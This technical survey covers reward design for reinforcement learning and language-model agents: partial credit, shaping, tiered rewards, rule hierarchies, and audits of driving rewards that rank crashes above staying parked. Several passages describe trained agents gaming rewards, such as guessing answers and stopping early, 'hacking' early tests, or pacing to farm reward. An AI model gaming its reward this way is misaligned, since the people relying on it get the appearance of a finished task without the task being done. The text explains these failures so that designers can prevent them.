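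On the shortest problems, crediting by segment did slightly worse than the binary reward. On longer ones, the model learned very little from the binary reward, and the longer the problem, the more it mattered where in the attempt the credit went. This fits the paper's theoretical analysis, in which the signal-to-noise ratio of the binary reward falls exponentially with the number of steps.

The results on competition maths are less clear. After training on difficult problems, the model solved 25.8% of the training problems per attempt, against 20.3% with a binary reward. It scored higher on the 2025 HMMT competition (37.9% against 35.4%) but lower on the 2025 AIME (53.5% against 56.0%).

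### Rerunning the checks after every turn

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that carry out tasks in software over many turns. Each task has executable checks that decide whether the agent succeeded. *ProCredit* runs these checks after every turn and uses the share that pass as the potential. The reward for a turn is c times the change in that share, with c set to 0.5, and a successful attempt earns another 1 at the end.

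In their example, a user asks for the wake-up alarm to ring at 06:00 and for the other alarms, Gym and Work, to be off. That gives three checks. Attempt A reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. Attempt B changes the time and turns off Gym but forgets Work. Attempt C does everything. The scores are

- A: 0
- B: 0.5 × ⅔ = 0.33
- C: 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

A binary reward would treat A and B alike. ProCredit standardises the three scores as GRPO does, which gives −0.78, −0.35 and +1.13. This uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the version in earlier examples. For each turn, ProCredit then adds the reward from that turn onwards, minus the average over all turns in the group. The table shows the total credit per turn.

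| Turn | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the alarm list | −1.44 | −0.69 | 1.96 |
| Set the alarm to 06:00 | – | −0.69 | 1.96 |
| Turn off Gym | – | −0.85 | 1.80 |
| Turn off Work | – | – | 1.63 |
| Declare completion | −1.44 | −1.02 | 1.46 |

Credit falls by 0.17 after each turn that passes a check, so in attempt B training discourages the useful turns less than the premature declaration. Reading the list gets as much credit as the change that follows it, because the same rewards are still to come at both turns. Turning Gym on and off again would add nothing to an attempt's score.

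ProCredit would rank B above A even without C in the group. Such differences appeared in 54.9% of the groups without a success when Ma and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, and in 38.6% when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model.

They tested three Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on AppWorld's standard test, averaged over three training runs.

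| Method | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, binary reward | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Best of four methods using a binary reward | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| GRPO with final progress added to the score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| ProCredit with gamma at 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

ProCredit's lead over the best binary method is 4.1 points for the smallest model and only 0.2 for the largest. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to larger models producing fewer groups in which every attempt fails. On ToolSandbox, another set of tool-using tasks, ProCredit beat GRPO by 2.4 to 3.6 points, but the test had only 21 tasks.

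Discounting did far more damage. With gamma at 0.95, the shortest attempt received the most credit in over 90% of the groups where every attempt succeeded, and the models learned to stop early. On the hardest tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model used 24 turns instead of 31, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. The turn rewards also omit the shaping formula's gamma factor, so at 0.95 they no longer cancel when an attempt returns to an earlier state.

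### What the two proofs leave out

Both methods come with proofs that have the same gap. Ma and colleagues prove that every successful attempt scores at least 1 more than any failed one. They also prove that, if some policy succeeds with certainty, the policies with the highest expected score are those with the highest success probability. They note that without such a policy, the score trades success for partial completion at a rate set by c. AppWorld's tasks meet the condition because AppWorld is deterministic and has a reference solution for every task.

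However, the condition is about what some policy could do, and a model in training may be far from certain to succeed. Safe partial credit can then still score higher than a risky attempt to finish. Suppose a task has ten checks or ten reasoning points. A cautious policy always reaches nine of them and never finishes, while a bold one finishes with probability p and otherwise achieves nothing.

Under Progressive Point Matching, the cautious policy earns 9 and the bold one earns 10p, so the bold policy earns more only if p exceeds 0.9. Under ProCredit, they earn 0.45 and 1.5p, so p must exceed 0.3. ProCredit is much safer here because it rewards success separately, and a smaller c would lower the threshold further. Strict potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies that sometimes fail, but neither of these methods does.

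### Whether training reaches the optimum

Even strict shaping only preserves which policy is best, and training may never find that policy. A model may stall, for example, on programs that pass eight tests. If the corridor's designer reversed the potentials, so that A had 0.8 and D had 0.2, walking to the exit would still be optimal. But the first three steps would each carry a penalty of between 0.22 and 0.26, and an agent that hadn't yet found the exit would have good reason to turn back.

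Even a good potential doesn't always help much. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 comparison on a simulated humanoid robot, learning was only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary ones. The potential-based rewards were less sensitive to how the designer scaled them, which saves some tuning.

Ma and colleagues' results more directly separate the effect of which policy is optimal from the effect of how training assigns credit. ProCredit and the version of GRPO with final progress give each attempt the same score, so their objectives have the same optimal policies. They differ only in how they divide credit among the turns. With the smallest model, ProCredit's task completion rate was 6.1 percentage points higher than that of the GRPO version, which did slightly worse than a binary reward.

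Fu and colleagues also found that a model did worse when trained with a longer token limit. They trained it on maths problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts, once with a limit of 4,000 tokens per attempt and once with 8,000, and tested both versions with a limit of 16,000. With 8,000 tokens, the model learned to guess an answer and stop early. They think it was trying to finish within the limit, whereas at 4,000 tokens success was out of reach and all the reward came from intermediate points. Full credit for skipped points may have contributed to the guessing, since a lucky guess earns every point in the solution.

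## Setting the levels so that a better outcome always pays more

Under strict potential-based shaping, partial credit cancels out by the end of the episode. A designer who wants the agent to keep some of that credit has to choose reward amounts that rank the outcomes correctly. Giving each better outcome a larger reward is not enough, because outcomes also differ in how long they take and how likely they are.

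*Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions on the reward amounts. A designer can check these conditions without knowing how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

### When one policy is clearly better than another

Their main example is a small grid from a well-known AI textbook, with one goal square and one lava square. Moves sometimes slip sideways, and reaching either square ends the episode. Policy A dominates policy B if, for every number of steps t,

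- A is at least as likely as B to have reached the goal by step t, and
- A is at most as likely as B to have reached the lava by step t,

and the two policies differ somewhere. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. If A reaches both the goal and the lava more often than B, neither dominates the other, and Zhou and colleagues express no preference between them.

### Three levels

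Suppose the agent gets one reward on reaching the goal, another on reaching the lava, and a third, the background reward, for every other step. Let W be the value of wandering for ever:

W = background reward ÷ (1 − γ)

The three-tier condition is

lava reward < W < goal reward.

Let W be the return from never reaching the goal or the lava. If the goal reward is above W and the lava reward is below it, every policy that maximises the expected return is Pareto-optimal. An episode that reaches the goal at step t returns W + γᵗ × (goal reward − W), and one that reaches the lava at step t returns W + γᵗ × (lava reward − W). Reaching the goal sooner therefore gives a higher return, and so does reaching the lava later. It follows that a policy that dominates another always has the higher expected return, so a dominated policy can't be optimal.

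A reward can rank lava below background and background below goal and still lead to a dominated policy. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards in that order for the textbook grid, and 90.5% of them led to one. The share depends on the range of the draws, but a high failure rate is not surprising. If we draw three numbers uniformly between −1 and 1 and sort them, only about 8% of the draws meet the condition at a gamma of 0.9.

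They also compare three rewards by hand, again with a gamma of 0.9.

| Reward | Lava | Background | Goal | W | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | −1 | −0.1 | 1 | −1 | Pareto-optimal |
| G | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Pareto-optimal |
| B | −1 | −0.9 | 0 | −9 | Dominated |

Reward B fails because the penalty for each ordinary step is almost as large as the penalty for the lava. Wandering forever adds up to a penalty of 9, while entering the lava ends the episode for a penalty of 1. Reaching the lava after 3 steps returns −3.17, while reaching the goal after 5 steps returns −3.69. B gives the lava a higher return than the goal whenever the lava is at least two steps closer.

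Reward R has a lava reward exactly equal to W, so it narrowly misses the condition, but it still gives a Pareto-optimal policy. Meeting the condition rules out dominated policies, but a reward can sometimes avoid them without meeting it.

### More than three levels

With subgoals, a designer may want more levels. For k tiers numbered from worst to best, the general condition is

r₁ < r₂ ÷ (1 − γ) < r₃ ÷ (1 − γ)² < … < r_k ÷ (1 − γ)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 0,

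where the agent receives its current tier's reward at every step and the best tier ends the episode. At a gamma of 0.9, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies by 10, so rewards of −111, −11, −1 and 0 meet the condition: −111 is below −110, −110 is below −100, and −100 is below 0.

One step in any tier then brings a larger penalty than staying for ever in the tier above it. The penalty for one step in tier 1 is 111, while the total penalty for staying in tier 2 for ever is 110. For one step in tier 2 it is 11, compared with 10 for staying in tier 3 for ever. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to move up and never fall back.

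The gaps grow quickly as γ approaches 1. The table's rule for every γ is to divide the reward of the tier above by 1 − γ and subtract 1.

| Gamma | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −111 | −11 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −10,101 | −101 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.999 | −1,001,001 | −1,001 | −1 | 0 |

Neural networks learn poorly from rewards this large, so Zhou and colleagues rescaled them to lie between −1 and 0. With five tiers and a gamma of 0.99, the best two tiers are then only about a millionth apart. They lowered gamma to 0.5 for these experiments, which keeps the tiers distinct but means that a reward 20 steps away counts for only about a millionth of its size. Even with the lower gamma, using more than five tiers slowed learning in a task with four connected rooms.

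In general, though, their agents learned faster with tiers than with a penalty of 1 per step. On the flag-collecting grid from the 1999 shaping experiments, tiers also led to faster learning than potential-based shaping that used the tier rewards as potentials. The shaped agent was far slower when its value estimates started at zero. With negative potentials, discounting makes the bonus for staying in the same tier positive. At a potential of −11, for example, the bonus is 0.9 × (−11) + 11, or 1.1. The agent therefore valued familiar actions above untried ones and explored less. Starting the value estimates very high removed this problem, but learning was still faster with tiers.

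### What the tiers leave undecided

Pareto-optimality does not determine how to trade off success against failure. Suppose a bold policy reaches the goal 80% of the time and the lava 10% of the time, while a cautious one reaches the goal 60% of the time and the lava 1% of the time. With a background reward of 0, a goal reward of 1, a lava reward of −1 and no discounting, the bold policy has an expected reward of 0.70 and the cautious one 0.59. If the lava reward is −5 instead, the figures are 0.30 and 0.55. Both settings meet the three-tier condition, so a designer who prefers the cautious policy can meet it and still give the bold one a higher expected reward.

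With more than three tiers, the penalty for falling back can also stop the agent from reaching the goal. Zhou and colleagues extend the three-tier argument by treating all higher tiers as goals and all lower tiers as obstacles, but the agent can enter a lower tier and come out again. Suppose it is in tier 3 and must take one step through tier 2 to get round a wall and reach the goal. If the total penalty is 11 for the detour and 10 for staying put forever, the optimal policy never reaches the goal. Tiers based on the number of flags collected avoid this problem because the agent never has to give a flag back, but tiers based on distance to the goal don't.

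The general condition also assumes that an agent can't stop early. All its rewards are zero or negative, so ending the episode saves the agent from later penalties. If a model editing a date function needs three more steps in tier 2 before its program works, its discounted penalties for finishing total 11 + 9.9 + 8.9, or about 29.8. If it can submit the broken program after one step, its penalty is only 11. Finishing becomes the better choice only if the designer adds a penalty of more than about 21 for submitting a broken program. To make finishing better however many more steps in tier 2 the program needs, the added penalty would have to be 110, the discounted total for staying in that tier for ever.

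### Capping partial credit

A simpler way to fix the order is to keep the total partial credit for any failed attempt below the lowest score for full success. When an incomplete date function got 0.2 per passing test and a complete one got 1, an incomplete function that passed nine tests scored 1.8. At 0.1 per test, an incomplete function can score at most 0.9, so every complete one scores higher.

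The lowest success score may be much lower than the usual one. Zhou and colleagues evaluated some of their agents with the standard reward of MiniGrid, a set of navigation tasks:

reward for success = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit)

A failure earns 0, and a success at the last moment earns 0.1. Suppose a designer adds 0.02 for each new square the agent visits. An agent that visits 30 squares and never reaches the goal earns 0.6, while one that visits 10 squares and reaches the goal at the last moment earns 0.3. If the designer limits the total for new squares to 0.05, even the slowest success earns more than any failure. The limit must apply to the whole episode, because a limit on each reward would still let the agent collect small rewards in a loop.

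Discounting lowers the limit further. If gamma is 0.99 and an episode can last 100 steps, a success reward of 0.1 on the last step is worth only about 0.037 at the start, which is less than partial credit of 0.05 given early.

A cap on partial credit ensures that a full success scores higher than a partial one, but not that trying for full success earns a higher expected reward than settling for partial credit. If the safe credit is 0.05, full success earns 0.1 and a failed attempt earns nothing, trying for full success has the higher expected reward only when its chance of working exceeds 50%. Lowering the cap lowers this threshold, but it does little about inversions in GRPO training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which makes even a small credit large in groups without a full success. Lowering the cap also doesn't help a designer rank one failure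 above another.

### Squaring the pass rate

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, kept partial credit for tests but made the last few tests worth more. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, on competitive programming problems. Some prompts also showed the model one of its own earlier programs and asked for a better one. The reward was

(tests passed before the first failure ÷ number of tests)².

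Squaring the fraction of tests passed lowers the reward for a program that passes the first eight of ten tests from 0.8 to 0.64, and for one that passes the first five from 0.5 to 0.25. A complete program still gets 1. This weakens the incentive to choose a reliable partial solution over a risky attempt at a complete one, but doesn't remove it. If a model can choose between a reliable eight-test program and a rewrite that either succeeds completely or gets nothing, the rewrite now needs a 64% chance of success to match the reliable program's expected reward, down from 80%.

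Squaring the scores also changes what GRPO reinforces, but only when a group contains at least three different scores. Otherwise, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels the effect. If four programs score 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, squaring raises the complete program's advantage from 1.13 to 1.39 and lowers the 0.8 program's from 0.60 to 0.44.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two versions of the LiveCodeBench benchmark. In the last two columns, the model could make up to 16 attempts at each problem and had to recheck its program even after it passed the public tests.

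| Reward in training | Version 5, one try | Version 6, one try | Version 5, up to 16 | Version 6, up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 62.7 | 55.2 | 71.3 | 62.1 |
| Binary | 64.2 | 55.4 | 70.6 | 61.4 |
| Share passed before the first failure | 68.2 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 65.1 |
| The same share, squared | 70.4 | 61.6 | 76.0 | 67.8 |

Both forms of partial credit clearly beat the binary reward here, whereas plain pass rates brought no lasting gain on ordinary Python problems. One likely reason is that many prompts here showed a failed program without identifying the error. Fu and colleagues note that the model rarely corrected these programs, so a binary reward would often have given no signal.

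The evidence for squaring itself is weaker. With one try, the squared reward beats the unsquared one by about three or four problems on each version, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs. It attributes the lead to less "hacking" of early tests, but doesn't measure how often the model did that under each reward.

Squaring can't correct a bad ranking of failures, because it never changes which of two scores is higher. But stopping at the first failure can change the ranking, depending on the order of the tests. The shortcut that returns every date unchanged scores 0.64 if the eight easy tests come first, but 0 if the first test requires a conversion. The program whose only error is leaving out leading zeros passes one of the two conversion tests, so putting that test first would rank it above the shortcut.

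### Gates for essential requirements

A hard first test acts as a gate, so an attempt that fails it gets no credit for anything else. A designer can build a gate explicitly by multiplying the partial score by 1 if the attempt meets an essential requirement and by 0 if it doesn't.

WebShop, a simulated online shop for testing language-model agents, has a score of this kind. An agent reads a shopper's request, searches the shop and buys something. As Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VH-GPO*, describe it, the score is

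product type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price met) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1),

where "price met" is 1 if the product is within the price limit and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the shopper wants a short-sleeved cotton shirt in red, size medium, for under $30. Sleeves and fabric are attributes, while colour and size are options, so there are five points to earn. Red cotton trousers in the right size and price range match four of them and would score 0.8 without the first factor. If their type match is 0, they score 0. (WebShop also allows type matches between 0 and 1, so only a complete mismatch closes the gate.)

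The gate stops easy requirements from making up for a missing essential one, but it doesn't change the ranking of outcomes that pass it. A blue shirt that is otherwise right also scores 0.8. If an agent has found one and wouldn't have enough steps to return to it after searching further, looking for the red shirt has a higher expected reward only if the chance of success exceeds 80%. A shopper who has no use for a blue shirt would want the agent to keep searching even at much lower odds. The gate also leaves GRPO with no signal when the agent buys trousers in every attempt in a group.

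### Returning to a binary reward

Li and colleagues avoided this choice between near misses and exact matches by using WebShop's partial score only for evaluation. In training, the agent received a reward of 10 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, minus 0.1 for each badly formatted action. An episode had at most 15 actions, so penalties couldn't exceed 1.5, and every success scored far above every failure.

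Apart from the small formatting penalty, a policy's expected reward is then proportional to its chance of an exact match. A near miss earns nothing, so settling for one can't earn more than a risky search for an exact match, and a policy with a higher success rate earns more however it fails. If the designer prefers some failures to others, this reward doesn't reflect that preference.

The drawback is that the agent learns nothing about the task when all its attempts fail. Li and colleagues tried to solve this with a second, frozen "teacher" model. When all eight attempts failed, the teacher took over from a state the agent had reached. If the teacher succeeded, the training software looked for an early point in its solution from which the agent could finish alone. The agent then trained on the teacher's actions up to that point and on its own successful ending.

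This raised exact matches on WebShop from 71.6% with plain GRPO to 77.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, and from 71.6% to 79.7% for a 7-billion-parameter one. In the larger agent's run, the teacher succeeded in only 29 of the 150 failed groups selected for help, and only 10 of those produced usable training examples. The teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model also trained with GRPO, so it may have lacked the skills for many of the tasks the agent failed.

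The agents also became better at near misses, even though they got no reward for them. After plain GRPO training, the smaller agent's average partial score was 86%, well above its rate of exact matches. The researchers didn't train an agent on the partial score, so their results can't show whether that would have worked worse than training on the binary reward.

### Rules in order of importance

Some tasks have several requirements of unequal importance, and an agent can't always meet them all. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner for self-driving cars that scores possible trajectories and chooses one to follow. The planner is meant to break a less important rule whenever that is the only way to keep a more important one. With three rules, numbered from most to least important, the possible sets of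 rules kept rank in this order, from best to worst: all three, rules 1 and 2, rules 1 and 3, rule 1 alone, rules 2 and 3, rule 2 alone, rule 3 alone, none.

If every rule earned the same reward, meeting rules 2 and 3 would earn more than meeting only rule 1. To preserve the order of importance, the reward for each rule must exceed the combined rewards for all the less important rules. With N rules, Veer and colleagues give a reward of aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ for meeting rule i, where a is any number above 2. To rank trajectories that meet the same rules, they add the average margin by which a trajectory meets or breaks the rules, with each margin between −a/2 and a/2.

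With three rules and a set to 2.01, the rewards for meeting them are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. Meeting rule 1 alone earns a reward of 8.12, which is 2.07 more than the 6.05 for meeting the other two. The average margins of two trajectories can differ by at most 2.01, so they cannot reverse the order. The rewards roughly double with each added rule, growing more slowly than the tiers require. With ten rules, the reward for the most important one is about 1,076.

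In simulated driving, the planner followed the order. When a stationary car blocked the road and the planner's car was going too fast to stop, it crossed into the next lane, or onto the shoulder if another vehicle occupied that lane. When it was going slowly enough to stop, it stopped and broke the minimum speed rule.

The proof compares trajectories whose outcomes are known, so it doesn't cover risks. Suppose rule 1 is to avoid a collision. A manoeuvre that certainly keeps rule 1 but breaks the other two has a reward of 8.12, ignoring margins. Another keeps all three rules 80% of the time and breaks all three the rest of the time, so its expected reward is 0.8 × 14.17, or 11.34. The manoeuvre with a 20% chance of a collision therefore scores higher, even though collision avoidance comes first. To prevent this, a designer needs to limit the probability of a collision or make the reward for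 rule 1 much larger. Veer and colleagues leave uncertainty about other vehicles to future work.

The version of the reward that the planner optimises also loses the strict guarantee. A reward that jumps from 0 to 8.12 at the exact point where a trajectory meets a rule gives the optimiser no slope to follow, so the planner replaces each jump with a steep curve. On the curve plotted for a two-rule example, a margin of 0.01 earns only about 57% of the full reward. With the same curve and three rules, a trajectory that barely avoids a collision would earn about 4.7 for rule 1, less than the combined 6.05 for the two lesser rules.

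Even with the right order, an optimiser can stop at a trajectory that is better than its neighbours but not the best. The planner therefore first scores 7,776 candidate trajectories and starts optimising from the highest-scoring one. This makes a weak result less likely, but it doesn't guarantee the best one.

### Orderings that no reward can express

Sometimes no choice of levels works. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some preferences over policies have no Markov reward that matches them.

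A simple example is an agent on a grid whose task is to always move in the same direction. Any direction is acceptable, so four policies succeed: always up, always down, always left and always right. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes these four policies better than all the others.

A smaller case shows why. Suppose a model writes a date function in two steps. It first chooses whether the parser reads dates as day-first or month-first, and then makes the same choice for the part that prints them. The designer accepts either convention as long as both parts use it. If the reward for the second step can't depend on the first choice, each part has its own reward for each convention. Without discounting, the totals obey

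(day, day) + (month, month) = (day, month) + (month, day),

because both sides add up the same four rewards. If both consistent programs earned more than both inconsistent ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So some inconsistent program must earn at least as much as some consistent one, whatever amounts the designer chooses. Discounting doesn't help, since it shrinks the second step's rewards equally on both sides.

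Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that, for a known finite environment, either finds a reward matching the designer's preferences or reports that none exists. They tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and under nearly every test condition, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward. They also proved that a preference can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. The three-tier condition carries over between environments partly because it leaves so many pairs of policies unranked.

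Several rewards used together can express more preferences than a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of Markov rewards that together pick it out. An easier solution for the date function is to have the state at the second step record which convention the parser uses. The designer can then give 1 when the printing step matches that convention and 0 when it doesn't.

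## Checking a reward for inversions before training

Many graded rewards add up several terms, such as points for progress, a penalty for each step and a bonus at the end. It is hard to see from the terms alone which outcome earns the highest total. A designer can find many inversions in the objective before training by using simple arithmetic to compare the totals for different outcomes.

1. List possible outcomes and rank them from worst to best without looking at the reward. The list should include doing nothing, stopping early, a trivial output such as a program that prints 0, and the slowest, clumsiest success.
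2. Compute the return of each outcome, using the discounting, penalties and time limit that training will use.
3. Compare the two orders. Any pair that the reward puts the other way round is an inversion.
4. Repeat the comparison with gambles, such as a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst.

In an example from Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 for a crash. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes earns 3, while one that stays parked earns 0. Anyone would prefer the parked car, so the reward fails at step 3 of the check.

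For step 4, take a bad outcome A, a safe outcome B and a good outcome C. The agent can have B for certain, or take a risk that ends in C with probability p and in A otherwise. The two choices have the same expected return when

p = (return of B − return of A) ÷ (return of C − return of A).

This is the earlier comparison between a safe credit and a risky attempt, but with whole returns instead of single rewards. The reward encourages too much risk if the designer would take the risk only at a higher p than this one, and too much caution if the designer would take it at a lower p.

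### Rewards that score a crash above staying parked

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied these checks to published work. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined 10 in detail. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so they had to get the missing details from the researchers behind the other nine.

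They compared three outcomes: a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, a car that never leaves its parking place, and a drive that reaches the destination. Nine of the 10 rewards allowed the comparison. All nine gave the highest return to reaching the destination, so a designer who compared only success with failure would have seen nothing wrong. But seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. (One of the seven came from a racing game, where Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards don't apply.)

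The table shows four of the nine rewards.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Turn at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Drive through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

In the town task, the car earned 1 for every metre along its route and lost only 0.00002 for total collision damage. In the roundabout task, a collision subtracted 10, but driving at the best speed added 4.9 every tenth of a second, so about a fifth of a second at that speed offset the penalty for a crash.

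(For the crowd task, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71. The reward as they define it gives about −2,342, and only that value produces the probability they report.)

### How many crashes a reward allows

The last two rewards in the table rank the three outcomes correctly, so Knox and colleagues tested them with gambles. At the intersection, the car lost 0.01 per time step and 10 for a collision, and earned 1 for getting across. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when the chance of a safe crossing is

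p = (−1 + 10.1) ÷ (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835.

At that probability, the car completes about 5.06 crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long and the crash happens halfway through one, so the car drives about 0.11 km per crash. Any policy that averages more than that distance between crashes has a higher expected return than staying parked. For the crowd task, p is 0.962 and the distance is 1.02 km.

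The researchers compared these distances with estimates for American drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash more per kilometre than any other age group. They multiplied the collision risk by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. Teenagers can legally drive but not drive drunk, so the two rates give rough bounds on the risk society accepts. Even the stricter of the two rewards would favour driving with a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk teenagers do.

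The comparison makes the rewards look somewhat worse than they are, because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police and average over all kinds of road, while the simulated cars drove only through difficult spots. These differences probably don't explain a factor of 2,000, though.

The result also depends on settings that seem unrelated to safety, such as the time limit. The intersection figure is based on a 20-second limit, but some scenarios in that task had a 60-second limit. In those, a parked car loses 3 instead of 1, which lowers p to 0.65 and the distance to less than 0.05 km. A longer time limit therefore lets a car crash more often and still score better than a parked one, even if the collision penalty stays the same.

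Knox and colleagues leave out discounting because they regard it as part of the learning method rather than the task. But a check of what training will favour needs to include it. Here, the discount factor of 0.99 used in training only raises the distance from 0.11 to about 0.14 km. In other tasks, such as the example of the program submitted early for partial credit, discounting can reverse the order.

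The designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000 to make the intersection reward as strict as the estimate for drunk teenagers, roughly 2,000 km per collision. A penalty that large can cause other problems. For example, if the training software clips rewards to between −1 and 1, it cuts the penalty to 1, and the audit no longer describes the reward the agent receives.

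A lenient penalty may help early in training. With the full collision penalty, an agent that still drives poorly may correctly learn that it does best by not moving, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent gets better. An audit should then use the final penalty, because it defines the task.

### Why designers miss these errors

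Designers usually develop a reward by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward and try again. In all eight driving papers whose authors described their process to Knox and colleagues, the reward came from some version of this method. According to Knox's slides, 92% of 24 expert practitioners surveyed had designed their most recent reward this way.

Trial and error catches some mistakes, and Knox and colleagues think it explains why they found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers. But trial and error tests the reward together with one learning algorithm and one length of training. An agent that learns slowly may never find the crash that scores higher than parking, and the designer will conclude that the reward is fine.

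In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used computational experiments to confirm that designers can overfit a reward to a learning algorithm and its settings, so that the reward that works best in one setup is not the best in another. They then watched experts design rewards in a controlled study and found signs of the same overfitting.

They also found that the experts typically judged one action in one situation at a time and rewarded it according to how good it was. This goes wrong because the agent maximises the total reward. In an example from Knox's slides, a reward of 1 for each step towards a goal scores every step sensibly, but, as in the corridor, the agent can collect more reward by pacing back and forth. A reward of −1 per step until the goal avoids this. Its total is also just the negative of the time taken, and returns with a clear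 meaning are much easier to audit.

### Measuring how far two orders agree

Step 3 shows whether a reward gets any pair wrong. A designer choosing between several imperfect rewards may also want to know how much each one gets wrong. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this. A person compares pairs of outcomes or gambles, the designer computes the expected returns of the same pairs, and the coefficient is

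(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X the number tied only under the reward, and Y the number tied only for the person. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

Their example is again a car. Arriving has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing is worth 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward, though a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings disagree on one of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Lowering the crash return to −100 makes the gamble worth −1 and raises the coefficient to 1.

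The coefficient stays the same when potential-based shaping is added or every reward is multiplied by a positive number, provided the outcomes in each pair start from the same situations. This is useful because neither change affects which behaviour is better.

But the coefficient doesn't show which pair is in the wrong order. Suppose another reward gives staying parked a higher return than arriving and orders every other pair correctly. It also has one disagreement in six and a coefficient of 0.67. A car trained on the first reward crashes on a tenth of its trips, while a car trained on the second stays parked forever.

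The coefficient also counts a tie as a fault. The table applies it to three programs for the date task. They pass ten, eight and two of the ten tests, and the designer ranks them in that order.

| Reward | Ten tests | Eight tests | Two tests | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Binary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 1 if complete, otherwise 0.2 per test | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

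The coefficient identifies the badly set reward. But it also ranks the pass rate above the binary reward. Training on the pass rate can settle on passing eight tests, so a designer shouldn't simply choose the reward with the highest coefficient.

### Two small user studies

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people with reinforcement learning experience. In the task, an agent on a small grid with food and water tries to spend as little time hungry as possible but can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw 12 ranked examples of behaviour and repeatedly chose between two rewards. They picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. Their reported mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale when they used the coefficient.

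The test favoured the coefficient because the researchers produced the "expert" ranking from the same measure they later used to decide which agent was better. The study also didn't count the time an expert would need to rank the examples.

In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips by hand. All participants saw the returns of both clips in each pair, and six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

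The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042) but is based on very few people. The smaller group's mean of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.20, which is possible only if one person's reward led to a landing nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. One more successful reward in that group would have removed much of the difference.

Participants still changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained a reward model to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. On three control tasks, this method matched or outperformed the usual way of learning a reward from comparisons.

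### Auditing a reward for a tool-using agent

The same arithmetic works for language models. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, trained models to handle customer-service requests when the software tools they call keep failing. Without partial credit, 38% of the training tasks gave every attempt the same reward, so they paid for required actions that an unfinished attempt had matched:

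- completed task: efficiency × repetition
- incomplete task: 0.3 × share of required actions matched × repetition.

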